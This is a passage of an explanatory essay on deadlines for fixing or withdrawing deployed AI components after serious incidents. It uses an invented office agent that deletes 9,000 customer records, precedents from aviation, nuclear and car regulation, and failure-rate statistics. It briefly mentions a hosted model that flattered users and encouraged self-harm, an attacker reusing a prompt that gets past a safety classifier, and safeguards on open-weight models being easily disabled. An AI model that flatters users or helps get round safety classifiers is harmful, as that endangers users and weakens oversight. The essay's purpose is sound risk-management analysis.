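# How quickly deployed AI components must be fixed or withdrawn after a serious incident

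## Repairing, replacing and withdrawing an AI component: the basic terms

When a widely used AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, someone has to decide how soon to repair it and whether people may keep using it in the meantime. Regulators of aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear reactors face the same decision because they also oversee many copies of one design in service at once, and they have written rules for it. The rules for AI are newer, and the terms are less settled. For example, a car owner who gets a recall notice expects a repair, but a recall under EU AI law takes the product out of use. People who disagree about "the deadline" after an incident are often thinking of different deadlines.

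An invented example will help distinguish the terms. A software company sells an AI agent for office work to 400 firms. The agent runs on a large language model that the company rents from an AI developer. On Tuesday 3 March, an employee of one customer, a wholesaler, asks the agent to merge duplicate entries in the customer database. The agent wrongly treats the records of 9,000 customers as duplicates and deletes them. The wholesaler's last good backup is three weeks old. The other 399 firms use the same agent and have noticed nothing wrong.

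### What can change, and who can change it

The agent is made up of components, which are parts that people can change separately. The model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user request. A safety classifier is a separate filter that checks requests or actions and blocks some of them. Tool permissions set what the agent may do in other software, such as whether it may delete a database record or only read it. Ordinary program code connects these parts.

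No single party controls the whole assembly. Under *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, the AI developer is the model's provider. The software company is a downstream provider because it builds a system around a model, and the wholesaler is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The wholesaler can cut the agent off from its own database within minutes, but this protects nobody else. The software company can rewrite the prompt, tighten the classifier and change the tool permissions for all 400 firms. Only the AI developer can change the weights of the model it rents out.

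A component's fleet is all of its copies or users in service at the same time, and the size of the fleet depends on where the fault lies. A bad line in the system prompt concerns 400 firms, while a fault in the weights also concerns every other product built on the same model, including those whose makers have no connection to the wholesaler.

It is not clear whether the wholesaler has suffered a "serious incident" in the legal sense. The definition in Article 3 covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The loss of 9,000 records might qualify as harm to property if it is bad enough. The definition also requires that the malfunction actually lead to the harm, directly or indirectly. If the wholesaler had restored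 everything from a fresh backup that afternoon, the event would probably fall outside the definition, even though the fault in the agent would be the same. In the wider sense, a serious incident is an event that causes or nearly causes grave harm, so it includes near misses.

### Interim measures, final fixes, replacements and withdrawals

The software company hears of the loss on Monday 9 March and that afternoon removes the agent's permission to delete records at all 400 firms. This is an interim measure, a quick step that lowers the risk until someone repairs the fault. The agent still misjudges which entries are duplicates, but it can no longer delete them.

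On 30 March engineers conclude that the model makes the mistake whenever a table has two address columns. Retraining the model to correct this would be the final fix, meaning the change that removes the fault itself. The AI developer might also replace the model with last month's version. This replacement is an interim measure if the old version runs only until the retrained one is ready, but it becomes the final fix if the old version never had the fault and stays in service.

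The software company could instead switch the agent off. EU law distinguishes a recall from a withdrawal, and its definitions of both differ from everyday usage. Under Article 3, a recall is any measure aimed at returning an AI system to its provider, taking it out of service or "disabling the use of an AI system made available to deployers". A withdrawal is a measure to prevent "an AI system in the supply chain being made available on the market". Switching the agent off for the 400 firms that already have it is therefore a recall, while refusing to sell it to any more firms is a withdrawal.

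Both definitions concern whole AI systems. Taking one tool away from an agent that otherwise keeps running does not fit either definition well, though a developer is likely to do this first. Below, "withdrawal" therefore has its broader everyday meaning of taking a component out of use for some or all users, temporarily or permanently. This includes what EU law calls a recall.

### Three deadlines and where each one starts

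A rule about incidents can set a deadline to report, a deadline to contain and a deadline to correct. The deadline to report sets when an authority must be told of the incident, and the deadline to contain sets when an interim measure must be in place. The deadline to correct sets when the required repair must have reached the whole fleet, and the period it allows is the compliance time. A developer can meet one deadline and miss another. The software company in the example contains the risk on the day it learns of it, might report within the week, and could still need months for the final fix.

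Each deadline also needs a starting point. A 30-day period counted from the event on 3 March ends on 2 April. Counted from 9 March, when the software company became aware of the event, it ends on 8 April. Counted from 30 March, when engineers found that a defect existed, it ends on 29 April, eight weeks after the records disappeared.

If the time limit for a fix or withdrawal starts at the incident, it can expire before anyone responsible knows the incident happened. Starting it when the developer becomes aware avoids that unfairness but gives the developer some reason not to look too closely at its own logs. Starting it when an investigation reaches a finding gives the developer a reason to investigate slowly. European aviation rules reduce these incentives by requiring manufacturers to run a system that collects, investigates and analyses reports of failures and near misses.

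Those rules also set several deadlines, which start at different points. Under the regulations that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies, a manufacturer must report an occurrence within 72 hours of identifying a possible unsafe condition, which may be long after the occurrence itself. If the hazard is immediate and particularly significant, EASA's guidance calls for a first notice by the fastest means available, with the full written report still due within the 72 hours. Within 30 days of notifying the authority, the manufacturer should report whether it has confirmed the unsafe condition, what its first investigation found and which containment measures it has put in place. The 30 days are a deadline for reporting containment measures, not for putting them in place. The complete analysis should follow within three months in principle, though EASA accepts that complex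 cases take longer and warns that a rushed analysis may itself harm safety.

When EASA orders a repair, it must state a compliance time, which runs from the order. The time taken to correct a fault can therefore differ greatly depending on whether it is counted from the incident or from the order, as a recent software case shows. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down without a command from the crew, which EASA attributes to a software update in one of the onboard computers. EASA issued an emergency order 29 days later, on 28 November, and it took effect the next day. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) restates the requirement that operators replace or modify the affected flight-control computer before the aircraft's next flight, apart from up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

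A compliance time, such as "before next flight", need not be a number of days. Regulators and manufacturers can count flights or hours of use instead, because risk depends on exposure, the amount of use during which an incident could happen. For an AI agent, the natural unit might be sessions or tool calls, and a busy fleet can run a great many of those in a day. In aviation, an estimate of the risk guides how long the period may be.

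### Service bulletins and airworthiness directives

Aviation distinguishes a manufacturer's advice from a regulator's order. A service bulletin is the manufacturer's instruction to operators to inspect or change a product. For owners who fly under part 91 of the US rules, which covers most private flying, it is advisory even if its cover says "Mandatory", as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Service Bulletins and the Aircraft Owner* (2023). The FAA describes a Cessna that ran out of fuel and crashed in 2017. The manufacturer had published a "mandatory" bulletin calling for an inspection of the fuel gauges within 100 hours of operation, but investigators found no evidence in the logbooks that anyone had done it. An airworthiness directive is the regulator's binding order to correct an unsafe condition. Under *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) in the eCFR, the online text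 of US federal regulations, the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. An operator who has not complied commits a violation on every flight. The FAA can also make a bulletin binding by writing it into a directive, and the directive prevails if the two conflict. In the A320 case, Airbus sent operators an alert on 28 November, and EASA made its instructions compulsory the same day. An AI developer's letter asking customers to install an update has, by itself, the standing of a service bulletin.

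### The range of corrections after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an early account of what an AI developer can do once a model is in use. According to the paper, there was very little public work on the subject at the time. It focuses on catastrophic risks, but its list of responses also works for smaller incidents, such as lost customer records. The list has five groups, and the right-hand column applies each to the invented agent.

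| Group | Examples in O'Brien and colleagues | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocking certain users, or keeping service only for approved ones | Only firms with tested backups keep the agent |
| Frequency limits | Caps on prompts, tool calls, end users or applications | The agent may change at most 50 records an hour |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Output filters, a shorter context window (the text a model can process at once), limits on autonomy, retraining to remove a capability | A classifier blocks bulk deletions |
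| Use-case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes uses, narrower versions of a model, limits on tools | The agent may read the customer database but not write to it |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market, powering off, destruction of the model, a ban on redeployment until an independent review | The company switches the agent off for all 400 firms |

Developers can combine these, and can trigger them manually or automatically. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers when a failure unfolds quickly, and manual ones when monitoring might miss the problem or the decision needs deliberation.

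Most of the entries are interim measures or withdrawals. The closest to a final fix is retraining a model to remove a dangerous capability, but the paper notes in a footnote that one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability. Developers therefore need different methods for quick steps and lasting repairs, and a deadline that is reasonable for one may be impossible for the other.

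Shutting down a model can break customers' applications, and O'Brien and colleagues think that in some industries it could lead to deaths or serious economic harm. Their examples of early shutdowns are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, withdrawn after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, withdrawn after three days. Neither had many dependent users. They worry that companies will be slower to withdraw a model once many other products rely on it. They therefore recommend that developers write the possibility of such corrections into their contracts, arrange fallbacks for customers in advance, and use lists of approved users so that, for instance, an emergency service keeps access when others lose it.

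### Hosted models and released weights

O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models whose access the developer, or another party upstream of the users, still controls. The software company could remove a permission at 400 firms in one afternoon because the agent ran on computers under its control. A developer has the same control over a hosted model, meaning one whose weights it keeps on its own or rented machines while customers send requests over the internet. Any change the developer makes reaches every user without action on their part. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), such a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down.

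Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading from the model-sharing site Hugging Face over 3 million times a month when the paper was written. Removing a download makes a model harder to obtain, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them.

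The other components are no easier for the developer to fix or withdraw. A developer can publish a safety classifier alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can easily disable it, and further training can remove the safeguards inside the model. The developer generally cannot monitor use either, so it may never learn of an incident. In that case, a deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident might never start.

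The developer's remaining option is to publish corrected weights and ask people to use them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that such updates work only if downstream developers adopt them, which nobody can guarantee. A cloud company that hosts a published model has partial control, because it can repair the copy it serves to its customers. If the hypothetical software company had built its agent on downloaded weights, it could retrain its own copy and protect its 400 firms, but other products built on the same weights would still have the fault.

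Aircraft manufacturers cannot remotely replace a part in an aircraft either, but regulators can get the work done because they know who operates the aircraft and can order them to do it. In the A320 case, the FAA sent its emergency directive directly to all known US owners and operators. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the order covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need the work. No comparable register exists for people who have downloaded a model, so even a regulator with the power to issue a binding order would not know where to send it.

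## What one incident shows about how often the next will come

The software company in the invented case has one wrongful deletion on record and must judge how soon to expect another. It needs an interim measure at once if the fault will probably recur within days, but its engineers have time for a careful repair if the fault may not recur for years. FAA staff had to make a similar judgment in 2018, when they estimated the future risk of the Boeing 737 MAX after one crash. A single event gives only a rough estimate of a failure rate, but the uncertainty in that estimate can be calculated with simple mathematics.

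### One event in N uses

Suppose the company's logs show that the 400 firms ran 10,000 merges in the three weeks to 9 March, and that one of them ended in a wrongful deletion. Call the number of uses N and the unknown chance of failure in each use λ (lambda). The expected number of failures is then μ = λN. If λ stays constant and one failure does not make another more or less likely, the number of failures closely follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

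P(k failures) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. The chance of no failures is therefore e^(−μ), and the chance of exactly one is μ × e^(−μ).

The exact 95% interval for the rate λ excludes rates so low that one or more failures would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that one failure or none would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The expected number of failures is μ = λN. Solving 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025 gives a lower limit of μ = 0.025, and solving e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025 by trial gives an upper limit of μ = 5.6. Dividing by N, the interval for the rate runs from about 0.025/N to 5.6/N.

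For the merging agent, this range runs from one failure in 395,000 merges to one in 1,800. The highest rate is about 220 times the lowest, and this ratio is the same for every N. A crash rate estimated from one crash in ten million flights is therefore as uncertain, in relative terms, as a deletion rate estimated from one deletion in 10,000 merges.

To find the probability of another failure, which the interval does not give, an analyst needs a Bayesian calculation. This starts from a prior (how plausible each rate seemed before the event) and updates it with the data. Analysts with almost no earlier information often use the Jeffreys prior, which for a Poisson count is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the failure rate. Its advantage is that it gives the same answer whether the analyst works in failures per use or uses per failure.

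If λ is the failure rate per use, the probability of one failure in N uses is proportional to λ × e^(−λN). Multiplying this by the prior, which is proportional to 1/√λ, gives a posterior (the updated belief about the rate) proportional to √λ × e^(−λN). The chance of no failure in N further uses at a given rate is e^(−λN). Averaging that chance over the posterior gives the integral of √λ × e^(−2λN) divided by the integral of √λ × e^(−λN). The integral of √λ × e^(−aλ) is proportional to a^(−3/2), so doubling a from N to 2N gives a ratio of (1/2)^(3/2), or 0.354. The chance of at least one more failure in the next N uses is therefore about 65%.

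The general version of this formula is in a paper on how much testing can establish about critical software, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Their prior has two adjustable numbers, a and b, which act roughly like a record of a failures in b uses. After x failures in N uses, the chance of surviving t more uses is

((b + N) / (b + N + t))^(a + x)

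The Jeffreys prior has a = 1/2 and b = 0. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, has a = 1 and raises the probability of a repeat from 65% to 75%. Setting both a and b close to zero gives 50%. With so little data, the choice of prior matters, but a repeat is at least 50% likely under all three.

The chance of a repeat also depends on how long the faulty component stays in service. Engineers in the invented case needed three weeks, from 9 to 30 March, to find the cause. If the company had left the deletion permission in place and use had continued at the same pace, the chance of another deletion in those three weeks would have been 65%. Over two days it would have been about 13%, and over 30 weeks about 97%.

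### A sound component or a defective one

The Jeffreys prior suits someone who knows almost nothing about the component. People usually know more, for example that most components of a certain kind are sound and a few have a serious defect. Suppose a component has a 99% prior probability of being sound, with an average failure rate of one in 10 million uses, and a 1% probability of having a defect that raises the rate to one in 10,000. It then fails once in its first 10,000 uses.

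A sound component would produce 0.001 failures on average over that exposure, so the chance of exactly one is about 0.001. A defective component would produce one failure on average, and the chance of exactly one is e^(−1), or 0.368. Multiplying each chance by the prior probability of that type of component gives 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for the sound component and 0.01 × 0.368 = 0.00368 for the defective one. After one failure, the probability that the component is defective is therefore 0.00368 / (0.00368 + 0.00099), or about 79%.

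Counting components gives the same result. Among 100,000 such components, 1,000 are defective, and about 368 of those fail exactly once in their first 10,000 uses. About 99 of the 99,000 sound ones also fail exactly once in their first 10,000. A component picked at random from these 467 has a 79% chance of being defective.

Before the failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 uses was about 0.7%. Afterwards it is about 50%, even though the count has risen only from zero to one. The result depends heavily on the prior probability and on the exposure:

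| Prior probability of the defect | One failure in 1,000 uses | One failure in 10,000 uses | One failure in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 98% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 79% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 48% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 4% | 0.0005% |

If only one component in 10,000 has the defect, a failure after 10,000 uses still leaves a 96% chance that the component is sound and failed by chance. In the right-hand column, the defect is less likely after the failure than the initial one in 10,000, because a defective component would have failed about ten times in that many uses. A record of one failure raises the probability of the defect up to about 69,000 uses and lowers it beyond that.

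The calculation includes only two possible failure rates. One failure in 100,000 uses is strong evidence against a defect that causes a failure every 10,000 uses, but it closely fits a defect that causes one every 100,000. An analyst who left out that milder defect would wrongly conclude that the component was sound.

In the 79% case, another 50,000 uses without a failure would lower the probability of the defect to about 2.5%. But if the component is defective, 50,000 more uses would cause five more failures on average, so waiting for evidence is acceptable only when the failures do little harm or happen in a test environment.

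### Confidence that rested on few uses

Many safety-critical products enter service with strong reliability claims and little operating experience to support them. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much reliability an assessor can justifiably claim from testing. If the assessor starts with no useful prior belief and sees a program run for some period without failing, the program has a 50:50 chance of surviving another period of the same length. To claim a median time to failure of a billion hours on that basis, the assessor would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing.

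In practice, assessors add confidence from other sources, such as good development methods. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that must have a median time to failure of one million hours and has run for 1,000 hours without failing. One prior that would justify accepting it has a = 0.11 and b = 837. Before the test, an observer with this prior already gave the program a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raises that only to 50%. Almost all the final confidence therefore comes from the prior belief.

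Suppose the program now fails and nobody changes it. The table below uses the formula to show how that failure changes the estimates of three observers who had all put the median time to failure at one million hours. The first two rows use priors from the paper, and the third uses a real service record of ten failures in about 14 million hours.

| Basis for the belief | Median time to failure before | Median after one failure |
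|---|---|---|
| Prior with the weight of 837 hours, plus 1,000 hours of testing | 1,000,000 hours | about 1,600 hours |
| Prior with the weight of 332,000 hours, plus 1,000 hours of testing | 1,000,000 hours | about 196,000 hours |
| Ten failures in 14 million hours of service | 1,000,000 hours | about 906,000 hours |

After a first failure, the observer with the service record lowers their estimate by less than a tenth, while the observer who relied mainly on the development method lowers theirs by a factor of more than 600. Both are reasoning correctly, because a first failure counts for more when few uses supported the earlier confidence.

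Writing down an exact prior is hard, and an assessor can easily choose one that is too favourable. Later work by Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues addresses this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some target, and the method then finds the least favourable prior that fits that statement. The 79% example already uses the least favourable rate for the defect. One failure in 10,000 uses is most probable if the true rate is one in 10,000, so if the sound rate stays at one in 10 million, no other defect rate would give a figure above 79%.

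According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have used the method to support claims that software has no faults, based on failure-free operation and experience with similar earlier systems. Such claims are especially fragile because a single failure caused by the software reduces the probability that it is fault-free to zero, leaving only what the assessor already believed about imperfect versions. The same paper describes an approach for autonomous vehicles by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. An operator starts with a small deployment and expands it as failure-free operation raises the lower bound on the chance of safe operation in the next period, so any early failures happen while the fleet is small.

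### How close one event came: precursor analysis

Counting failures is little use when the feared event has hardly ever happened. US nuclear regulators have long studied lesser events instead, estimating how close each came to disaster. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. An expert committee had recommended in 1978 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse such precursors. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the Three Mile Island accident, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

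The programme uses two measures. When something has upset the plant, such as a reactor trip (an emergency shutdown) or the loss of power from the grid, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the reactor core would be damaged given the upset and the equipment that failed with it. When equipment was broken but nothing upset the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page classes an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, as important if it is at least one in 10,000 and as significant if it is at least one in 1,000. For upsets, the lowest threshold can be higher at a particular plant, so that routine shutdowns do not qualify.

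A storm at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020 shows how analysts reach such a figure. Winds above 100 miles per hour cut all six power lines connecting the plant to the grid. The reactor shut down, two emergency diesel generators supplied power, and operators restored a grid connection about 25 hours later. Debris also clogged a strainer in the water system that cools one of the generators, so operators bypassed it. The core was not damaged. NRC slides for the *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* record that the emergency systems remained functional and that inspectors found no violations.

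The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) used an existing computer model of the plant and set four conditions to certain: the loss of grid power, the clogged strainer, a fire pump out for maintenance, and the failure to restore power within 12 hours. The generators had run successfully, but the analysis still gave them a chance of failing, because its purpose was to find out how often the same situation would end badly.

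The result was a conditional core damage probability of 8 in 10,000, more than 400 times the plant's threshold of 1.8 in a million. About 35% of this comes from the most likely route to core damage, in which both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems fail and nobody restores power within 30 minutes. Uncertainty about the model's inputs gives a range from 1 to 20 in 10,000. The result also depends on the model's structure, and would have been about ten times higher if the analyst had assumed that portable emergency pumps and generators would not help. Doubling the chance that one generator fails while running would have raised it by 89%.

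To get the yearly risk, an analyst multiplies the conditional probability by how often the upset occurs. If such a storm struck a plant once every 50 years, a hypothetical figure, it would add about 1.6 in 100,000 to the yearly risk. A figure for one plant does not automatically apply to another. The NRC (2021) analysed eight other plants for a similar combination of lost power and clogged cooling water, and found that the risk varied greatly with location and design. At all eight, the increase in risk was below the level at which the NRC would consider immediate measures such as shutdown orders. It sent the industry an information notice, which required no action.

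Most reported events do not come close to disaster. Screeners set aside 141 of the 165 event reports issued in 2024 and passed on 24 for analysis (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The annual report lists 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk. An unweighted count of incidents would therefore be a poor measure of the danger.

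AI developers could apply the same reasoning to an agent. In the invented case, an analyst would treat the wrongful deletion as certain and assume the other protections fail at their usual rates. Suppose customers approve a merge preview without reading it half the time, and one customer in ten has no recent backup. If the two failures are independent, the chance that a wrongful merge ends in permanent loss is 5%. The estimate is still 5% if the affected customer had a recent backup, so a near miss also provides evidence. The NRC can estimate its inputs from equipment records and detailed plant models. A developer would first have to collect comparable data on its customers' habits, and its estimate would probably be less reliable.

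### Where the arithmetic fits AI and where it fails

All copies of a model have the same weights, so they share any fault in them from the day of release. In this respect the calculations suit AI better than machinery such as aircraft parts, which may crack because of their age or a manufacturing flaw that other parts do not share. An analyst can pool the uses of all 400 firms into one N, and a deletion at the wholesaler is evidence about the component at the other 399.

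Firms that use the same faulty model can face different risks. The model in the invented case goes wrong whenever a table has two address columns, so a firm that merges such a table every Friday will lose data every week, and a firm that never uses one is safe. The pooled rate is the share of merges that involve such a table. Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that a program's reliability always depends on the environment it runs in. If the software company signs up a hotel chain whose tables all list a billing address and a delivery address, failures will rise sharply even though no component has changed.

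Replacing the model may not remove the fault either. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of a program. The versions tended to fail together more often than if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for any version. A failure in one model is therefore some evidence against another, especially if the same developer trained both on similar data. The strength of that evidence is unclear, and Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity between products.

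Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may succeed once and fail the next time. A few successful replays therefore don't rule out a fault in the component. Suppose the model deleted records in 2% of its attempts at a table with two address columns. An engineer who replayed the wholesaler's request 50 times would have a 36% chance of seeing no failure, and would need 149 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

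Replays are still a great advantage. An engineer can run an agent on a copy of the database as often as the budget allows, whereas an airline cannot repeat an accident. Repeated runs quickly give a good estimate of how often the component fails in that situation. How often the situation arises remains uncertain, but it may be possible to estimate that from the logs.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that test evidence for a reliability claim come from the same version of the software. An AI developer that changes the system prompt weekly may therefore have far fewer relevant uses than its total count. Dropping the earlier record entirely would be too strict if the change was small, but counting all of it assumes that the change had no effect on reliability. Growth in use also makes a repeat more likely, even if the failure rate per merge stays the same. If the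 number of merges doubles over the next three weeks, the chance of a repeat rises from 65% to 81%.

The Poisson formula assumes that one failure does not affect the chance of the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops this assumption for safety-critical software. Its model has two unknown probabilities, the chance that a run fails and the chance that a run fails when the one before it failed. An assessor therefore needs to know both the number of failures and how many came immediately after another. If the second probability is one-half, failures come in streaks that average two, and the gaps between streaks are longer than the overall failure rate would suggest.

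Their model partly covers deliberate misuse. Nobody tries to repeat an accidental error, but an attacker who finds a prompt that gets past a safety classifier can send it again and pass it to others. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 had succeeded before, and the successful prompt now works on 20% of attempts. Ten more tries with that prompt give an 89% chance of another success, so the rate measured before the attack is a poor guide to the rate after it. A developer should therefore find out early whether an incident was an accident or an attack.

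### Which incidents people notice

The calculations so far also assume that someone notices every failure. In the invented case, the loss of 9,000 records was hard to miss, but a firm that lost 12 might never realise it. If customers notice only one wrongful deletion in ten, the true rate is ten times the observed one, and its interval becomes 0.25/N to 56/N. The 65% figure would then be the chance of another deletion that customers notice, and at least one more that they miss would be nearly certain.

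Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty, even with mandatory reporting. In December 1977 a test at Davis-Besse revealed that both emergency feedwater pumps were inoperable. The plant had not needed them in an emergency, but the fault rates at 3 in 100 on the programme's scale, thirty times the threshold for a significant precursor. In 2024 inspectors identified a failed diesel generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana as a precursor, and Hunter lists no event report for it. Staff can also miss the importance of an event that has been recorded. The NRC reported that its staff overlooked a serious fiscal year 2023 medical event at a Kansas City hospital until July 2025, when they identified it as a candidate for the agency's list of abnormal occurrences.

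More scrutiny after an incident can make a stable fault look like it is getting worse. If publicity raises the share of deletions that customers notice from 10% to 50%, reports will increase fivefold even if the component deletes data at the same rate as before. An analyst comparing the weeks before and after needs to allow for the change in attention, or use logs that record deletions whether or not a customer complains.

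Choosing a component because it failed biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sound components, each with a true failure rate of one in 10 million, for 10,000 uses each. On average, there will be one failure in total. Someone who looks only at the component that failed and calculates the 95% interval for its failure rate will get a lower bound of one in 395,000, about 25 times the true rate. The two-hypothesis calculation avoids this error if its prior reflects how rare defects are among all 1,000 components.

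The choice of when to stop counting has a smaller effect. If the analyst counts uses from release until the first failure, instead of over a period fixed in advance, the upper end of the interval falls from 5.6/N to 3.7/N. The Jeffreys prior also changes, which lowers the chance of a repeat over the same exposure from 65% to 50%.

Searching the existing record is often the quickest way to learn more. If the software company checked the logs of all 10,000 merges and found three earlier deletions that nobody had reported, it would have four events instead of one. The exact interval would then run from 1.1/N to 10.2/N, with an upper end about nine times the lower, compared with 220 times for a single event. The search needs to cover all the firms, because checking only those that complained would miss unnoticed losses.

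## When regulators treat one incident as enough to act

A developer can choose to act on a probability, as the software company might after its one wrongful deletion. A regulator that wants to force a repair on every copy in service needs legal grounds, which differ between sectors. Aviation law sets no minimum number of events. US car law generally requires a "significant number" of failures but can accept fewer when the cause is known. One attack is enough to put a software flaw on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used. In a lawsuit, one earlier accident can help prove that a manufacturer knew of a danger.

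### Aviation: a fault that other aircraft probably share

Under the FAA's rule in the eCFR, an airworthiness directive depends on whether an unsafe condition is "likely to exist or develop" in other products of the same type, not on the number of events. A single event is enough if it reveals such a condition, and an inspection that reveals one before anything has gone wrong is also enough. In the A320 case, the fault was in a flight-control computer that other aircraft also carried, so the JetBlue event was evidence about all of them.

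*GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition*, which the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) adopted from European guidance, explains when a condition counts as unsafe. It starts from the fact that an aircraft's approval rests on assumptions, for example about how often a component fails, how well crews apply procedures and how mechanics maintain the aircraft. An event in service matters because it may show that an assumption was wrong.

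After a system fails in service, analysts work out whether the aircraft still meets its safety objectives for hazardous and catastrophic failures, using what they now know about how and how often the component fails. If nobody can show that it does, the authority assumes that an unsafe condition exists. A single failure usually leaves a lot of doubt, and under this rule that doubt counts against the aircraft. Where a failure can stay hidden until a maintenance check, the guidance calls for a cautious estimate of its probability.

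Poor maintenance of one aircraft is the guidance's main example of an event that may not justify a directive. Suppose an airliner loses hydraulic pressure because a mechanic connected a pipe to the wrong port. If the mechanic ignored a clear manual and the ports are hard to confuse, the problem is probably limited to that aircraft. But if the ports are identical and side by side, other mechanics will make the same mistake, so the problem extends beyond that aircraft even though every part worked as designed.

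To tell these cases apart, the CAA recommends a systematic review of the error, covering which design features prevent or permit it, whether the system alerts people to it, how clear the manuals are and whether similar events have happened before. The remedy may be a new manual, an inspection or better training, and the CAA can make any of them compulsory. The same review would suit the wrongful deletion. The software company might blame the employee who approved the merge, but if the preview did not show that 9,000 records would disappear, employees at the other 399 firms could easily make the same mistake.

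Some systems get stricter treatment because they matter only when something else has failed. Regulators often require fixes to faulty emergency backups and fire detection, since it is difficult to show that an aircraft is safe enough without them. The CAA may also order repairs to flight recorders, which don't directly prevent accidents but help investigators explain them. Comparable AI cases would be a safety classifier that fails to block a dangerous request and defects in the logs that engineers need to reconstruct an incident.

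### Cars: a "significant number" of failures

US car law gives more weight to the number of incidents. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called *Wheels*. In September 1968 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote to the agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about an accident in which a wheel on a General Motors (GM) pickup truck had failed and someone was hurt. That one report was enough to open an investigation, but the agency had to prove a defect to order GM to notify every owner.

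GM had fitted about 810,000 of these wheels to some 200,000 trucks. It argued that the wheels were not defective because they broke only when owners overloaded the trucks. The government argued that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause, and the trial judge agreed. The appeals court rejected both positions. It held that a component is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". The court counted failures from foreseeable abuse by owners but excluded those from ordinary ageing and wear.

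In a footnote, the court explained that a "significant" number of failures means only more than a trivial number. What counts depends on the component's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable components and how important the component is to safety. The number need not be a large share of the components produced, and normally will not be. The government had statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, or about one for every 1,900 wheels fitted, which the court thought clearly significant. The government did not have to identify the flaw in the metal, because for a part meant to last as long as the vehicle, the failures alone created a presumption of a defect. GM could rebut it by proving that owners had abused the trucks in ways it could not have foreseen.

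The hard question was how much overloading a manufacturer should expect. The court thought it unforeseeable that anyone would load one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds. But the plate on each truck gave a maximum of 7,500 pounds, and the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700, so an owner might have exceeded the real limit while following the plate. The court sent that question back for trial, more than six years after Nader's letter. It acknowledged that manufacturers might use the abuse defence to delay repairs, and noted that Congress had since allowed the government to order provisional notices while a case continued.

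A manufacturer can also narrow the order by proving that failures occur only in one distinct kind of use. The court's example was a part that fails in police cars but may not be defective in family cars, because police drive differently. The software company could make a similar argument if only firms with two address columns were at risk, but it would have to show the other firms were safe.

The number of incidents helps the government only when they are clearly failures of the component. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government claimed that the rear wheels of GM's X-cars locked too early during braking and caused skids. But cars also skid on wet roads or when drivers brake too hard. The court contrasted this circumstantial evidence with the broken wheels of the 1975 case, which it called "tell-tale" signs of a defect, and the government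 lost. Many AI incidents are ambiguous in the same way as skids. A log can prove that an agent deleted a record, but if someone harms themselves after months of conversations with a chatbot, it is much harder to show that the chatbot failed and that the failure contributed.

### Dangerous defects that have hurt few people

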